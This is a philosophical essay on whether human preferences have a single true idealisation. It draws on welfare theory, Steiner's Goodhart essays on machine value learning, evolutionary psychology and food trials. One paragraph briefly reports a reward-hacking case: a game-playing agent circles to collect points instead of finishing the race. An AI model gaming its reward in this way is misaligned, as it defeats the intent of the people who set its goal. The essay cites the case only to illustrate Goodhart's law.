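# Do human preferences have a single true idealisation?

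## What preference, choice and idealisation mean

What people want depends a good deal on where they are and what state they are in. A hungry shopper fills a basket differently from one who has just eaten, and someone giving up smoking may crave a cigarette all month and be glad afterwards not to have had one. So many philosophers and some economists distinguish what a person wants now from what the same person would want after some correction, such as getting better information or waiting for a craving to pass. The usual name for such a correction is idealisation, and people often call the resulting preferences the person's true preferences. People disagree about whether true preferences exist, whether a person has only one set of them, and whether anybody could find out what they are.

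Suppose a woman named Nadia eats crisps most evenings, even when there is soup on the stove. If she had grown up on soup, bread and fruit, she would have thrived on them and missed nothing. If someone injected her with a certain drug, she would crave another injection every morning without enjoying it. Which of these facts shows what Nadia wants? The crisps seem the obvious answer because she actually chooses them, but she did not choose the shops and advertisements around her. Anyone who dismisses the craving for the drug needs to explain why the craving for crisps is different. The plain food would have been good for her, but that seems to be a separate question from what she wants.

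### Preference and its neighbours

A preference is a comparative attitude. To prefer soup to crisps is to favour the soup over the crisps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) similarly defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to somebody (soup might be better than crisps without anyone favouring it), and comparative because it ranks one thing against another, whereas "good" applies to one thing on its own. Hausman adds the word "total" in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023). On his account, the preferences that economists work with take in everything the person regards as relevant to the choice, including taste, health and a promise to a friend, since a preference that left out the promise would predict the wrong choice. Erik Angner disagrees, arguing in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) that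 preferences in economics need no explicit definition of this kind. This disagreement can stay open as long as it is clear whether an author means a ranking all things considered or a ranking in one respect.

Preference and choice come apart when the chooser has a false belief. If Nadia buys crisps because she thinks the shop has run out of soup, she may still prefer soup, and Hausman concludes that nobody can infer preferences from choices without knowing something about beliefs. People also have preferences about things they never get to choose, such as which lottery prize they win. (Some economists define preference by choice, as "revealed preference", and they have to describe such cases differently.)

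Desire is a looser notion than preference. Nadia can badly want both soup and crisps, and we can't infer from this which she favours. The word is also ambiguous. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, discusses Justin Gosling's case of a man who longs to go for a walk, gets a note from a depressed acquaintance, and with a sinking heart goes to sit with him instead. The man says he did not want to make the visit. He is right if wanting something means finding it attractive, but wrong if it means being disposed to go and get it, since nobody forced him. In Hausman's total sense he preferred the visit, although only the walk appealed to him.

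Nadia's drug is a version of a case by Derek Parfit, which Heathwood quotes, and it separates preference from pleasure. Parfit's addict wakes each morning with an extremely strong desire for an injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful in itself, but the desire becomes extremely painful if an hour passes without the drug. The supply never runs out. So every day the addict prefers taking the drug to not taking it, but never enjoys it. One can fairly object that the addict is only avoiding the pain. Warren Quinn's example involves no such pain. A man is in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off, and he gets nothing out of doing so. But one can doubt that he prefers anything at all, since he may just have a sort of tic.

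Hausman and Heathwood give examples of people preferring outcomes that do not improve their welfare, meaning how well their lives go for them. In Hausman's example, Abigail would like the Republicans to win back the Senate but rightly believes that the result will not affect her own interests. In Heathwood's, two friends both badly want the last slice of pizza, and one lets the other have it by falsely claiming to be full. The craving lasts all evening, but the liar would not take the choice back. The liar got the preferred outcome but, Heathwood thinks, was worse off for it.

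So Nadia's thriving on plain food is a fact about her welfare, and perhaps about a preference she would have had in another life. Her eating crisps in the evening is a fact about choice. The drug would give her a desire, and presumably a preference too, without any pleasure.

### Rankings and utility functions

Economists usually require preferences to be complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever she ranks a first option at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, she also ranks the first at least as high as the third. For example, if Nadia prefers crisps to bread and bread to soup, she must also prefer crisps to soup.

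Given both conditions, one can turn her ranking into numbers. Each food's number is how many foods on the list she ranks level with it or below it, counting the food itself. Crisps get 3, bread 2 and soup 1. These numbers form a utility function, which assigns a number *u*(x) to each option x so that *u*(x) > *u*(y) exactly when she prefers x to y. The counting method works for any finite list but can fail with infinitely many options. The standard exception, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*, is a person for whom the smallest extra amount of one good outweighs any amount of another.

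The numbers 100, 7 and −2 would have worked as well as 3, 2 and 1, because a utility function of this kind represents only the order of Nadia's preferences. Preferences between gambles can also fix the relative size of the gaps, but that takes further assumptions. Hausman warns against thinking of utility as a special good that people pursue. The question of whether Nadia has one true utility function should therefore be understood as a question about her ranking. Three foods can be ranked in thirteen ways, counting ties, and the claim would be that exactly one of these rankings is hers.

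Now suppose Nadia prefers crisps to bread, bread to soup, and soup to crisps. No utility function fits these preferences, because the number for crisps would have to be larger than itself. According to a well-known argument, she can also lose money for nothing. She starts with crisps and pays ten cents to swap them for soup, which she prefers. She pays another ten cents to swap the soup for bread, and another ten to swap the bread for crisps. She then has crisps again and is thirty cents poorer. The argument assumes that she will always pay for the next swap, no matter how much she has already paid, but a real person would probably notice what was happening.

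Rankings also shift with context, meaning anything that changes a choice without changing the available options, such as hunger, wording or surroundings. In Hausman's example, Jack has no settled preference between one scoop of ice cream and two. Which he prefers depends on how much dinner he has eaten, whether he is on a diet, and whether the second scoop is likely to drip on his suit. Hausman replies that, strictly speaking, people rank complete states of the world, not scoops. He admits that this is an idealisation in another sense, a simplification that no actual mind fits.

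### What an idealisation corrects

Nadia's choices, cravings and statements suggest that she favours crisps, so that is her apparent preference. An idealisation is a procedure for correcting apparent preferences, and the result is an idealised preference. In Richard Arneson's version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, this is what someone would prefer after thorough deliberation, with all the relevant information, in a calm mood and with no errors of reasoning.

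Idealisation combines several different kinds of correction. The simplest is correcting a false belief. Nadia avoids the soup because she wrongly thinks it contains pork, and she eats it once someone tells her it doesn't. She may also lack information, such as how the salt in it affects her blood pressure. Lack of experience is harder to correct, because if she has never tasted a fig, no description can fully replace eating one. Correcting for passing states like hunger, anger or a craving means waiting, or working out what she would say if she had waited. And if her preferences form a cycle, the correction has to change at least one of them.

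If Nadia's preference was based on a false belief, she will normally agree that there was something to correct. But she can be hungry without being mistaken about crisps, and it is not obvious why her ranking after dinner should overrule her ranking before it, especially when the question is what to eat when hungry.

One could let Nadia decide that. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, or about how others should interpret and correct them. An addict who wishes he didn't want to smoke has one. Nadia would have one if she told whoever cooks to go by what she says after meals. Meta-preferences like hers can select an idealisation. But she also has them in a particular state, such as hungry or full, and if she gave the instruction when she was full, a sceptic will ask why that moment should count.

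### Existence, uniqueness and identifiability

Someone who talks about Nadia's true preferences may be claiming up to three things: that she has true preferences at all (existence), that there is only one set of them (uniqueness), and that evidence could show which set it is (identifiability). One can accept existence and deny uniqueness, or accept both and still think that no evidence could show what her true preferences are.

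In *Preference Satisfaction and the Good* (2001), Michael Philips argues that the preferences a person would have if fully informed may not be preferences she has now. A child in a remote village in New Guinea might, if she knew everything relevant, prefer life on a ranch in Montana, but she has no such preference now because she does not know what Montana or a ranch is. Philips argues that if she ended up there and flourished, it would not be because she had satisfied a preference she already had. The objection seems strong against corrections this large, but it is weaker against small ones. When Nadia learns that there is no pork in the soup, her new preference for it follows from things she already wanted, such as a hot meal and no pork.

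Incomplete preferences may or may not have a unique idealisation. Suppose Nadia cannot say whether she prefers soup or bread. There may be a single answer that she would reach by reflecting or by trying both. Or she could settle the question either way, and nothing about her now determines which. She then has several possible complete rankings, and no fact makes one of them hers rather than another. Or perhaps no amount of thought would settle it, as in the encyclopedia's example of a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. A permanent gap is compatible with uniqueness, since her one true set of preferences might leave the two options unranked.

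The circle of crisps, bread and soup makes more trouble. Reversing any one of the three comparisons removes it:

| Comparison reversed | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| crisps over bread | bread, soup, crisps |
| bread over soup | soup, crisps, bread |
| soup over crisps | crisps, bread, soup |

Each repair changes one judgement, and each leaves a different food at the top of Nadia's ranking. Consistency alone gives no reason to choose one repair over the others, so if one is right, something else about Nadia must make it right.

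A failure of uniqueness can look like a failure of identifiability, because in both cases the evidence fits several rankings. The test is to imagine having all the evidence. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, an essay on machines that learn human values, Charlie Steiner considers the possibility that even the exact state of his brain would allow different inferences about what he wants. He thinks that several such readings could all be acceptable, and that they need not be treated as competing guesses at a single truth. If so, there is nothing left to discover. But that conclusion needs an argument, because a preference can exist and still be hard to infer.

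Uniqueness can mean either that there is one correct procedure for idealising preferences or that all acceptable procedures give the same result. The second can be true without the first. Suppose Nadia appears to rank crisps first, bread second and soup last. Under one procedure, she learns about the salt and then ranks soup first, bread second and crisps last. Under another, she learns nothing new but is asked again after a meal, and she gives the same new ranking. Perhaps nobody can say why either procedure should be the correct one, but her idealised ranking of these three foods is the same under both.

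If Nadia instead put bread ahead of soup after a meal, both procedures would still place crisps last. A friend deciding between crisps and soup would then have an answer, but a friend deciding between soup and bread would need a reason to trust one procedure over the other. Even a single correct procedure could give two results. For example, calm reflection on all the facts might end with soup if Nadia hears about the salt first, and with bread if she hears about the price first.

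The claim that there is a single true idealisation depends heavily on which procedures count as "acceptable". A procedure that reversed every ranking would give different results from all the others, but nobody would see that as a threat to uniqueness. Someone who defends uniqueness by pointing to agreement among acceptable procedures therefore needs a standard of acceptability other than agreement itself.

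### Why the answer matters

Some theories of welfare hold that a person's life goes better the more her preferences are satisfied. Few philosophers count every preference, and preferences are usually corrected first. If acceptable ways of correcting Nadia's preferences give different results, such a theory gives several answers about how well she is doing. Heathwood avoids this by rejecting idealisation and counting actual desires, but only desires for what a person finds genuinely attractive.

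The question becomes uncomfortable when applied to paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good. Philips notes that preference theories were appealing partly because they were democratic, as nobody's taste outranked anybody else's, and that they lose this appeal once only rational preferences count. If Nadia has one idealised preference and others can find out what it is, a person who takes away her crisps can claim to be giving her what she herself wants. If she has several, that person has chosen one of them for her.

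The same holds for people who don't want to interfere but have to act for someone else. A relative who shops for Nadia while she is too ill to answer questions can go by what she usually buys, or by what she would ask for if she knew what her doctor knows. Steiner discusses this problem for machines and proposes that they learn from people how those people want to be modelled, which makes meta-preferences part of the evidence. The relative could do this too, if Nadia has ever said how she wants others to work out her preferences.

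## The argument from changing environments

Nadia lives a minute's walk from a shop full of crisps, and she wants crisps. If she had grown up on soup and bread she would want those instead, and after a few injections of a drug she would want the drug. These changes alone are weak evidence that she has no true preferences, since people also want an umbrella when it rains and sunglasses when it's sunny, and nobody thinks they lack true preferences as a result. The argument's force comes from what somebody would have to decide to correct for such changes.

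Charlie Steiner's *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of five essays about machines that learn what people value, develops this argument at length for human values in general. The version below is a reconstruction, including its numbered premises and its examples of crisps, soup and an injected drug.

### The premises

1. Nadia's apparent preferences vary with her environment.
2. Anyone who wants to correct them must choose an environment, a boundary between Nadia and her surroundings, a method of inference, a way to resolve conflicts, and a way to extend the result to new cases.
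3. No combination of these choices is privileged, meaning that nothing about Nadia or the world makes it the correct one.
4. Different combinations give different results.
5. Therefore Nadia has no unique set of true preferences.

An observer who watches Nadia at home will record a preference for crisps, but would have recorded a preference for bread after the other childhood. It is less obvious that the observer must also choose a boundary between Nadia and her surroundings, but the drug shows why that choice matters. If the drug in her blood counts as part of her, her craving for another injection is as much hers as her hunger is. If it counts as part of her surroundings, an observer who wants to know her preferences should subtract the drug's effect.

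Suppose she says she would rather have soup, and then eats crisps. An observer will rank crisps first if he trusts her choices, and soup first if he trusts her statements. Even if he trusts only her statements, he has to decide which one to use when she says "soup" at noon and "crisps" at nine at night. He could use her latest answer, her most frequent one, or the one she gave when she was calmest.

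New cases are even harder. Suppose someone invents a wafer that has very little taste but produces bliss. Nadia has never accepted or refused one. If the observer has described her as a person who likes pleasant sensations, the wafer goes to the top of her ranking, but if he has described her as a person who likes salty food in front of the television, it goes near the bottom. *Ethics is not geometry*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, holds that if you take a set of propositions out of an existing agent and build a new agent that applies them in a different environment with better logic, you can't claim that the new agent has the same values. This seems too strict, since people move abroad and learn to reason better, and we usually think they have kept their values. But anyone who says the values are the same needs to give an argument for it.

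*Values weren't complex once*, another LessWrong essay, questions the premise that preferences vary. It argues that modern people and hunter-gatherers have fairly similar motives for their plans, such as happiness, meaning and validation. But the environment has changed, so plans with these motives no longer lead to more descendants as reliably as they once did. Nadia's two childhoods would then have given her one preference, say for tasty and filling food, and two ways of satisfying it. That may well be true of some of her preferences, but only if they are described broadly, and a broad description can leave out what she cares about. For example, someone who loves ice cream will not accept lard and sugar instead. The observer therefore also has to decide how broad the description should be.

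The claim that no combination is privileged is too strong. Inferring Nadia's preferences from her star sign is plainly worse than watching her or asking her, so some combinations are better than others. The argument needs two combinations that rank some pair of options in opposite ways, with nothing making either combination better than the other. It also needs the assumption that Nadia's true preferences, if she has any, are whatever the best correction produces. Someone who thinks of a preference as a settled fact about her, like her blood group, will not accept this assumption, because a blood group does not depend on which test the laboratory uses.

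### Steiner's models of a person

The sequence is named after Goodhart's law, the observation that people who aim at a measurable stand-in for what they want tend to get the stand-in and lose what they wanted. A test of a hundred questions may be a good guide to how much pupils know, but if schools aim only at high scores, they will teach only those hundred answers. Applied to human values, the law seems to make the task hopeless, because a machine that learned a nearly correct version of what Nadia wants and pursued it with great force might bring about a world in which the small remaining error mattered enormously. Steiner agrees that pursuing a stand-in forcefully causes trouble, but he doesn't think the trouble can be a departure from a person's true values, because he thinks nobody has a unique set of them.

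Steiner uses models instead. A model of a person is a simplified description that predicts what she will do and also attributes preferences to her. When Steiner says that he likes dancing, he is thinking of his day as made up of activities like taking the bus or playing computer games. When he says that he likes the taste of sugar, he is thinking of sensations that last a few seconds, like the feel of sandpaper. Both descriptions fit him, and neither is a rougher version of the other. Taken separately, though, they can imply different ways to live, since he could get more sugar by never leaving the house to dance. He finds it obvious that he should not live like that.

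A good model predicts a lot for its size. An observer with a description of every atom in Nadia's body could predict her perfectly, but would have to conclude that she wanted whatever she did, or that she wanted to follow the laws of physics. So the observer has to simplify, and Steiner thinks no single amount of simplification is right. He compares this to approximating pi with a fraction. No fraction is the true approximation, since 22/7 is easy to remember, 355/113 is much closer, and which is better depends on what you need it for.

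An opponent can use this comparison against Steiner, because both fractions approximate pi, and pi determines which is closer. If Nadia's preferences are to the models as pi is to the fractions, then she has true preferences and the models approximate them with different accuracy. Steiner has to say that the models approximate Nadia, the whole physical person, and that preferences appear only in the models. That position is coherent, but it is exactly what the opponent disputes, so the comparison illustrates Steiner's view without supporting it.

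Even if there are no true values to check a model against, we can still check it against other models. *Goodhart*, the last essay in the sequence, restates Goodhart's law as the claim that when somebody optimises hard for one model of Nadia, the result is terrible according to other reasonable models of her. In easy cases the restatement makes no practical difference. For example, OpenAI once trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and the program learned to drive in circles collecting bonuses, crashing and on fire, without ever finishing the race. Every sensible model of the programmers implies that they did not want this.

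The hard cases lie outside what Steiner calls a domain of validity, the range of situations in which a model works. Newton's mechanics, for example, works well for cars but badly for anything moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. A model of someone's preferences also has a limited domain, and one can often tell where it ends because models that used to give similar results begin to diverge. Two models might even keep predicting the same behaviour from Nadia while implying completely different things about what she wants. The difference in what they imply about her wants then marks the edge of the domain.

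Steiner imagines ten models of one person's tastes in food. Nine rate a certain meal at 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it at 1,000 out of 10. All ten rate an ordinary dinner at 8. The first meal's average rating is 101.8, so a cook who goes by averages will serve it, while a cook who goes by the median or the most pessimistic model will serve the ordinary dinner. Steiner thinks averaging would be right if exactly one of the models were true and the cook did not know which. He denies this, so he feels free to give more weight to the pessimistic models, and he thinks most people would want others to treat them this cautiously. He does not want to end up in a situation where one reasonable description of him implies that he is ecstatic and the others imply that he is confused.

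The caution is sensible, but it doesn't require giving up the idea of true preferences. Someone who believes that one model is true can still doubt that it is the enthusiastic one, though the doubt has to be severe. The strange meal beats the ordinary dinner on average if the cook gives the enthusiastic model more than about a 0.6 per cent chance of being true. The believer also has another reason for caution, because anyone who searches many options for the highest rating will tend to find one whose rating is mistaken. And the figure of 1,000 means little unless all ten models use the same scale. If a utility function represents only an order, its numbers can be stretched without changing that order, and Steiner himself counts the comparison of preferences across models as an unsolved problem.

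Steiner relies on a person's meta-preferences to choose between models of that person, which makes the procedure circular. Nadia's relative may go by what she says after meals because she once said to, but the relative already needs some model of Nadia to tell whether she meant it. *Goodhart* acknowledges this circularity and treats it as acceptable. He also grants that where such a process ends can depend on where it starts. The decision to study Nadia's wants, rather than the "goals" of the evolution that produced her, comes before any evidence about what she prefers. Steiner hopes to land somewhere in a blurry region of values that one could reasonably attribute to a person, which is a much larger target than a single point.

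Steiner credits Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on this problem, with many of these ideas. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, Armstrong also describes human values as changeable, manipulable, contradictory and underdefined. Yet he wants to synthesise a utility function from a person's partial preferences. A commenter on Steiner's last essay thinks Armstrong wants this because an agent with a utility function, unlike other systems, is stable when it reflects on itself. Someone could agree with Armstrong that Nadia would be better off with a single consistent ranking but not think that she had one all along.

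### Preferences about environments

A commenter on the sequence agreed that preferences vary with the environment but denied that this is a problem. He would prefer apples in the environment of his distant ancestors, prefers Doritos in the modern one, and would prefer simulated wafers that trigger artificial bliss in some transhuman future, where technology has profoundly altered people. He concluded that whoever feeds him should find out which environment he is in and choose the food accordingly. If they also control the environment, they should put him in the one he prefers, which he thinks is the one with the wafers. This requires only that his preferences be coherent within each environment and that his preferences among environments be coherent too.

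Like the umbrella example, this shows that variation alone does not rule out true preferences. Nadia can have a single ranking that includes "crisps in the modern environment, bread in the other one", as long as she ranks combinations of a food and an environment. An argument against true preferences therefore needs more than the first premise.

Steiner replied that people don't have a coherent set of preferences even within one environment. When he says "apple" to someone who offers him an apple or Doritos, that person uses the answer to adjust a model of him, rather than reading a value directly from his brain. People are also sometimes irrational, so a ranking will not fit what they do even when their environment stays the same. The reader's plan builds a large set of preferences out of smaller, local ones, but somebody still has to infer the smallest ones directly from the person, which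 means making all the same choices about boundaries, methods and conflicts. For example, someone inferring Nadia's preferences would have to decide what to conclude when she says "soup" but reaches for the crisps in the same kitchen on the same evening.

This is a good answer, though it shifts the argument from changing environments to conflicts within one person at one time. The plan has a further problem, which would remain even if every local ranking were coherent. As the reader himself saw, his modern self wants to move to the transhuman environment, but his ancestral self finds the offer frightening and wants to be left alone.

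Let *f*(*e*) be the environment a person would most like to live in if she were living in environment *e*. An environment is a stable end point if *f*(*e*) = *e*, meaning that a person living there would choose to stay. Suppose she would prefer to stay in the ancestral environment if she lived there, to move to the bliss environment if she lived in the modern one, and to stay in the bliss environment once she was there. Then the ancestral and bliss environments are both stable end points. Even if she follows her own preferences at every step, where she ends up depends on where she starts, because she will stay in the ancestral environment if she starts there but move permanently to the bliss environment if she starts in the modern one.

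Suppose there are only two environments, and a person in either one would prefer the other. A villager might long for the city, for example, and then long for the village once she moved. Following her preferences would send her back and forth indefinitely, so there is no stable end point.

If a person would become a different self in each of three environments, and each self would move to its favourite of the three, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible sets of favourites. In nine of these, the person ends up in the same environment wherever they start. In the other eighteen, there are several stable end points, or from some starting points the person keeps cycling between two or more environments. So coherent preferences in every environment don't guarantee a single answer. The count doesn't estimate how likely a single answer is, because nobody knows how often real people fit each pattern.

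The reader compared this problem to that of a man who prefers oranges while holding an apple and apples while holding an orange. He argued that any creature with varying preferences would need a technique for such cases, so there is nothing special about environments. He may be right, but he did not supply the technique, and the obvious candidates don't work well. A vote among the selves favours the bliss environment two to one, but that tally relies on someone's choice to count one ancestral environment instead of three (a forest, a coast and a savannah). Letting the present self decide gives a clear answer, but only by privileging the modern environment.

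The stability of an end point is also weak evidence that it deserves respect. A drug that makes people want more of it will produce a stable end point whether or not it does them any good, and Parfit's addict, who never enjoys the injections, could have reached one. The ancestral self may likewise be stable only because it can't imagine anything else. If one of these end points deserves more respect, the reason must lie in how the person got there or in what she finds there, which experiments on craving and enjoyment could partly establish.

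### Hidden preferences or none

Another reader of the sequence agreed with Steiner that no tidy description in terms of beliefs and desires fits a person perfectly, but found this uncontroversial and a little boring. The reader thought the interesting claim would be that no such description comes close, and that Steiner hadn't shown this. In the reader's view, the list of choices about environments, boundaries and methods shows only that a good description would be hard to find or define, not that one is impossible. Steiner replied that he was mainly arguing against a naive picture in which a person has a utility function and one can measure a machine's success against it. He also conceded that he needed to be clearer about what he was claiming.

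The objection is strong. Steiner concludes against uniqueness, but his list bears most directly on identifiability. Nadia has exactly one blood group, even though a laboratory has to choose a test, a sample and a way of settling conflicting results before it can report it.

An ordinary case helps show what else the argument would need. Suppose Nadia drives to work although there is a slower and safer train. On one description, she wants above all to stay alive, and she drives because she has a poor feel for small risks. On another, she willingly accepts a small risk in return for an extra half hour in bed. Both descriptions fit her driving equally well, and there is a theorem that behaviour alone can't separate what a person wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it. But a friend who talks her out of driving does her a favour only if the first description is right.

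So far this is only a problem of evidence, which the friend might solve by telling her the accident figures and seeing whether she switches to the train. But suppose she already knows the figures, drives anyway, feels a stab of fear whenever a lorry passes, and sometimes wishes she took the fear more seriously. A perfect brain scan would add detail about the fear and the wish, though it is hard to see how it could settle whether the fear is part of what she wants or merely gets in the way. Steiner's conclusion looks plausible in cases like this, because the remaining disagreement seems to be about how to sort the facts.

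A defender of true preferences can still say that we lack the right concepts. In a related discussion, someone trained in systems biology recalled once being sure that living things are inherently messy, then later deciding that the mess was in the available descriptions. The line between Nadia's real wants and her mere biases might look messy for the same reason, and nobody can rule this out in advance. A neat concept would not be enough by itself, though. Biologists can judge an account of a cell by what it explains and predicts, but two accounts of Nadia might explain and predict equally well and still have different implications for whether to talk her out of driving.

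Even if Steiner is right that there is no fact about what Nadia wants overall, there can still be facts about whether someone has served her well, which some may worry the view rules out. One can say that Nadia definitely prefers one option to another when every acceptable correction ranks them that way, and that otherwise the matter is open. A relative who filled her kitchen with spoiled food could not defend this as what she wanted on some description, because no acceptable description has that result.

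The rankings that all acceptable corrections share also form a consistent set. If each correction puts soup above crisps and crisps above going hungry, each also puts soup above going hungry. There is only one such shared set, so a defender of uniqueness could accept all of Steiner's premises and reply that this incomplete ranking is Nadia's single set of true preferences. This reply has some merit, because a true set of preferences doesn't have to rank everything. But the shared set shrinks as one admits more corrections. People who disagree about which corrections are acceptable will therefore disagree about what it contains, and it may well not settle whether Nadia should be eating crisps.

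### Evolution as the favoured origin

One way to stop the list of corrections from growing is to argue that one environment is special. Roger Dearnaley's *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (2025) gives this status to the environment in which humans evolved. Evolutionary psychology explains behaviour as the product of natural selection, and Dearnaley proposes to define human values as the adaptations that humans share, as social animals, for preferring some outcomes to others. His examples include a liking for flowers, parks, seashores and temperatures around 75°F, along with honesty and a sense of fairness.

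He doesn't claim that this yields a complete ranking. Shared human intuitions firmly rule out killing everyone but barely constrain the geography of Jupiter's moons, so many utility functions are compatible with them. The same is true of Nadia. If her evolved nature settles only that any food is better than starving, all thirteen possible rankings of crisps, bread and soup remain open. The proposal would therefore restore uniqueness, at best, for the incomplete set of preferences that humans share, and would leave most of Nadia's own preferences undecided.

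Dearnaley gives this origin priority over others because the definition is scientific and clear, evolutionary theory makes predictions, and nobody has to solve the old problems of moral philosophy first. These are good reasons to start a research programme there, but they don't give Nadia a reason to favour her evolved tastes when they conflict with her later ones. Dearnaley says he is describing what humans value and making no claim about what is really right. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, separate the technical problem of getting machines to act on an intended set of values from the normative problem of which values those should be. A clear definition of "human values" doesn't by itself solve the normative problem.

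Dearnaley illustrates this problem with food. Humans evolved a love of sugar and fat, which gives some of them diabetes and heart attacks in a modern environment. He considers what machines should do about it. They could respect the love of sugar and let people die from overeating, or follow the values people would have if they had evolved to suit their present environment. They could also look for a compromise, or change the body instead by developing better versions of the weight-loss drug Ozempic. He admits that evolutionary psychology doesn't really answer the question, because it predicts best when a species has had time to adapt to its surroundings.

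For such cases Dearnaley falls back on Eliezer Yudkowsky's older proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, which asks what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Dearnaley adds "and also were more evolved", though perhaps only up to a point. When a commenter objected that this continued Yudkowsky's proposal rather than replacing it, he largely agreed and admitted that his subtitle had oversimplified. The concession matters because a privileged environment was needed to settle cases like Nadia's crisps, where the evolved taste is clear but Dearnaley himself says that something else may have to overrule it.

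Other commenters doubted that there is one evolved set of values. One argued that shared genes produce different blood types and might likewise produce people with different moral outlooks. Dearnaley answered that his definition covers only what the great majority share. He also suggested that an adaptation might be conditional. If people who grow up in a dangerous society reliably come to put more weight on social cohesion, then that whole pattern is part of human values. This is a reasonable answer from a biologist, but it again makes preferences depend on the environment. Evolution would have given Nadia a rule for acquiring preferences from her surroundings, but no way to decide which surroundings to prefer.

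His best defence is that reflection is an adaptation too. People notice that their instincts are harming them and try to override them, and Dearnaley points out that most people want some help with this, such as warning labels and a little nagging. If so, correcting the love of sugar is consistent with human nature. But then the reason to correct it is that people who think about their appetite for sugar would rather not be ruled by it, whatever the origin of that appetite or of the capacity to reflect. If Nadia thought it over and was content with her crisps, her ancestors' way of life would give nobody a reason to overrule her.

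## Wanting, liking and endorsing in the evidence on food and drugs

Even if Nadia's ancestry gives nobody a reason to overrule her taste for crisps, the way her appetite works might. Suppose she reaches for the bag every evening but enjoys the crisps no more than she would enjoy soup, and wishes she could leave them alone. Wanting, liking and endorsing usually go together, but here she wants the crisps more than she likes them and doesn't endorse the desire. Wanting, as psychologists use the word, is a motivational pull towards something. Liking is the pleasure she gets from having it. Endorsing is approving, on reflection, of having the desire and acting on it. Experiments can show whether a new diet or a drug changes one of these without changing the others, and therefore how much the examples of the crisps and the injected drug establish.

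### An old appetite and new food

People who distrust modern cravings often appeal to evolutionary mismatch, in which a trait that helped an animal's ancestors does harm in new surroundings. *Understanding eating interventions through an evolutionary lens* (Ahlstrom, Dinh and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to the evolved love of sugar and fat. It describes one bodily system that prompts eating when energy reserves are low and stops it when they are high, and another that responds to taste and can override the first. The override did little harm when rich food took a lot of effort to get, but now it can happen every day.

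Mismatch is a plausible account of why people overeat, but it doesn't help the argument from changing environments much, because it assumes that the taste for rich food has stayed the same while the food has changed. A forager who found crisps would presumably eat them too. So mismatch explains how the same preference can affect people's welfare differently, keeping them healthy in one place and making them ill in another, but it doesn't show that the preference itself changes.

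The past doesn't supply a natural menu for Nadia's true preferences either. A paleoanthropologist argues in Scientific American's *The "True" Human Diet* that it makes no sense to ask what the ancestral diet was. The Tikiġaġmiut of northern Alaska lived almost entirely on sea mammals and fish, while the Gwi San of the Kalahari got about 70 per cent of their calories from carbohydrate-rich foods, mainly sugary melons and starchy roots. People by the Sea of Galilee ate wheat and barley more than 10,000 years before anyone domesticated them. The variety had limits, though. According to *A framework for adequate nourishment*, three quarters of the modern forager communities in one study got at least half their energy from animals, and none got less than 14 per cent.

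But what people ate is weak evidence of what they preferred. The Gwi San may have eaten melons because the Kalahari had melons but no whale meat. People with very different diets could share a taste for the richest food available, as Nadia and her neighbour might, even though she eats crisps and her neighbour eats cheese.

Research on infants is better evidence that upbringing changes preferences. Ahlstrom and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned some mothers to drink carrot juice while pregnant or breastfeeding. Their babies later made fewer faces of dislike when they ate carrot-flavoured cereal. In other experiments, infants came to like a vegetable purée they had disliked within days of eating it. Experience can also reduce liking. Patients who ate ice cream before chemotherapy later had a weaker preference for that kind of ice cream, although it had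 not made them sick. So if Nadia had grown up on soup and bread, she might have enjoyed them more than she does now, and not merely eaten them because she had no crisps. Anyone who looks for her true preferences in what she really enjoys has to accept that her enjoyment also depends on her history.

### The feeding trials

Adults' eating changes much faster than this. In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) had ten men and ten women live on a hospital ward for four weeks. Each person got mainly ultra-processed food (industrial products made largely from cheap ingredients and additives) for two weeks and unprocessed food for the other two, in random order. The researchers matched the meals served for calories, sugar, fat, salt and fibre. They offered about twice as much food as each person needed and told everyone to eat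 as much or as little as they wanted.

People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one. They gained 0.9 kilograms on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kilograms on the other. Yet they rated the ultra-processed meals only 4.8 points more pleasant on a 100-point scale, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. People seem to have eaten much more of something they liked no better, but with only twenty people, the trial can't rule out that they enjoyed the ultra-processed food somewhat more. The ratings are compatible with anything from a slight preference for the unprocessed meals to an advantage of about eleven points for the ultra-processed ones.

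*Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* summarises a Japanese trial that found an even larger difference, 813.5 calories a day, but in only nine men who spent a week on each diet. It also points out that trials like Hall's compare very different foods, such as ravioli and baked cod, so the diets differ in more than processing.

Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026), in *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake*, think the effect in Hall's trial was probably temporary. Each day, people on the ultra-processed diet ate about 25 calories less than the day before, and the reviewers calculate that the difference between the diets would have been close to zero after another two weeks. This assumes that the decline would have continued in a straight line, which nobody observed. The difference was still 459 calories a day in the final week of each diet. Their other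 criticism, that the volunteers didn't shop, pay for food, see advertisements or eat with friends, seems more important for Nadia's case, because it means the trial left out most of what people blame for her eating crisps.

It is also doubtful that eating more shows a stronger preference. People in Hall's trial ate the ultra-processed meals faster, perhaps because the food was softer. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, tested the effect of texture by giving 41 people two diets that were both about 95 per cent ultra-processed and that matched in palatability, portion size and calories per gram. One diet had textures that people eat slowly, and the other had textures that people eat quickly. People ate 369 fewer calories a day on the slow diet, and differences in how much they liked the meals did not explain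 this. The fast diet had more fat, but texture still seems to have a large effect on how much people eat. Someone who eats more soft pasta than chewy bread before feeling full doesn't necessarily prefer the pasta.

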